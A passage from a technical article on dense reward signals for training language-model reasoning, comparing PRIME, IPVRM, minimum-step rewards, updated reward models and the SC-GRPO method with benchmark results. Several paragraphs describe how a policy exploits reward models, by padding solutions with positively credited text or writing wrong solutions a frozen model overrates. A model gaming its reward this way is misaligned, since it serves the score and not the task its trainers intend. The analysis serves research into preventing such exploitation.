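Subtracting an average reward per token, as PRIME does, keeps a policy from increasing its total reward by adding text with an average score. The policy can still increase it by adding text that scores above the average. The total subtracted also depends on how many tokens remain, so it is not strictly a baseline and can change which policy is best.

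Rewarding changes in a predicted value gives the policy less reason to pad its solutions, because the changes add up to the last prediction minus the first. Useless lines earn nothing unless they raise the prediction. IPVRM's credits lack this protection, because a constant positive score gives the policy credit for every extra token. Gao and colleagues standardise the credits across the solutions to each problem before using them, which should remove most of this effect.

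*Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) instead values a solution by its lowest step reward. To implement this, one can keep the lowest reward at its own step, set the others to 0 and sum as usual, which gives the last column of the table. The ten extra lines no longer change the return, and the policy can raise it only by improving the wrong step. This applies the same weakest-link assumption to training a policy instead of a reward model.

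The minimum also has weaknesses. Steps 1 and 2 get the same low return even though they are valid. One mistaken low score determines the value of the whole solution. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so training can favor very few steps, or a single vague one that the PRM doesn't score low. Training therefore still needs a check on the final answer. Taking the minimum over tokens would be riskier than taking it over steps, because with log-ratios the lowest-scoring token may just be an unusual word.

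### What fresh outcome labels can correct

A frozen reward model can't be corrected when the policy starts to exploit its errors. Cui and colleagues showed this with an implicit reward model that they had first trained on 500,000 additional solutions, because PRIME's usual one would have scored every token 0 if frozen. They measured how often the model ranked a right solution from the current policy above a wrong one. The frozen model's accuracy started high but fell as the 7B policy trained. When they instead updated the model on the policy's own solutions, its accuracy rose and the policy performed better.

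Surprisingly, a reward model that started as a plain copy of the policy produced a much better policy than the one first trained on the extra 500,000 solutions. The researchers suspect this is because the copy learned only from solutions like those it had to score.

Updating the reward model can also fail. On Llama 3.2 1B, Gao and colleagues found that plain updates drove IPVRM's accuracy towards chance and left the policy worse than a frozen reward model did. They attribute this to unbalanced labels, since most solutions to an easy problem are right. One correction weights each right solution by the problem's failure rate and each wrong solution by the problem's success rate. If three of four solutions are right, each right one gets a weight of 0.25 and the wrong one gets 0.75, so the two groups count equally. Another correction adds the log-odds of the problem's success rate to each score,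 so the reward model only has to learn how a solution differs from what one would expect on that problem. Either correction stabilised training, and using both worked best.

Fresh labels can prevent exploitation that shows up in the outcomes. If the policy starts writing a kind of wrong solution that the reward model overrates, the checker marks those solutions wrong, and the reward model's next update lowers their score. This correction comes one step late and works only if the updates are stable, but it seems to have been enough in PRIME's runs of up to 592 steps.

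Updating the reward model on new outcome labels does not even delay exploitation that leaves the outcome unchanged. If a correct solution contains ten pointless checks that receive positive credit, its label is still 1, and more outcome labels will never reveal that the checks were useless. The same is true of a wrong step that the policy reliably repairs. The accuracy that Cui and colleagues tracked would not reveal either problem, because it compares the scores of complete solutions.

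A reward model that ranks solutions more accurately doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. When Cui and colleagues updated the reward model before scoring the solutions with it, its accuracy improved but the policy's training rewards stayed about the same.

### The case for doing without a dense reward model

Many of these difficulties disappear if the policy trains on verified outcomes alone. In 2025, Cui and colleagues acknowledged that the leading reasoning models were trained this way and had not shown meaningful progress with dense rewards. They listed three obstacles: steps are hard to define and judge, step labels are too expensive to renew as the policy changes, and a separate reward model adds a training stage. By their account, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 had reached similar conclusions and kept PRMs out of their large-scale reinforcement learning. PRIME addresses the labeling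 cost and the extra training stage, but steps remain hard to define and judge, since a wrong step can be useful when it rules out an approach.

A newer approach keeps token-level credit but takes it from the policy itself. Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, call their version SC-GRPO. For each problem, the policy writes eight solutions. If at least two but not all are right, the method puts one right solution into the prompt and has the same policy reread each of the others, recording how much its next-token predictions change. If $D_t$ is the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the example, the weight of token $t$ is

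$$f_t = \frac{D_t}{D_t + c}$$

where $c$ is normally the 75th percentile of the divergences in the batch. With $c = 0.01$, a token with a divergence of 0.03 has a weight of 0.75, and one with 0.001 has a weight of 0.09. The method multiplies each token's GRPO update by this weight. Words that the policy would have predicted anyway hardly count, and the outcome alone decides whether the update is positive or negative.

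When all eight solutions sampled for a problem are wrong, GRPO provides no training signal. In that case, SC-GRPO gives a small bonus to solutions that differ from a randomly chosen failed one, to encourage exploration.

On Qwen3 8B, SC-GRPO averaged 47.4% over two mathematics, one coding and two agent benchmarks. GRPO averaged 39.4% and DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, averaged 41.6%. All three used the same data, number of solutions and training steps. Computation was close to matched, since rereading the solutions made a step 13% slower on code and 2% slower on mathematics. (The paper calls the gains 8.1% and 5.9%, but they are percentage points.)

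On coding problems, GRPO scored 39.6. Adding token weights raised the score to 41.4, and adding a novelty bonus raised it to 43.2, so only half the gain came from token credit. A rival method that weights by the policy's uncertainty scored 40.2. Applying the token weights to every problem, including those with one correct solution or eight, gave 36.6, which is worse than GRPO. The policy had also trained on these problems, but the evaluation used different, held-out unit tests. On problems from another site, Codeforces, SC-GRPO kept a 5.2% relative lead over DAPO.

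Shan and colleagues also tried using the same comparison as a target, training the policy to imitate the predictions it makes after seeing a correct solution. All five variants scored below GRPO, at 34.4 to 39.1. They argue that when several correct solutions take different routes, imitation pulls the policy towards an average of them that may not be a workable solution. This is another reason to be cautious about updates like DistRL's, in which a second model's predictions determine the direction of the change as well as its size.

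Deriving credit weights from the policy avoids a reward model that can become outdated, but the weights still don't measure whether a step is correct. A policy that has just been given a correct solution to the pen problem would assign a very low probability to the wrong result of 37, so training would reinforce the mistake more strongly than ordinary words, as with attention anchors.
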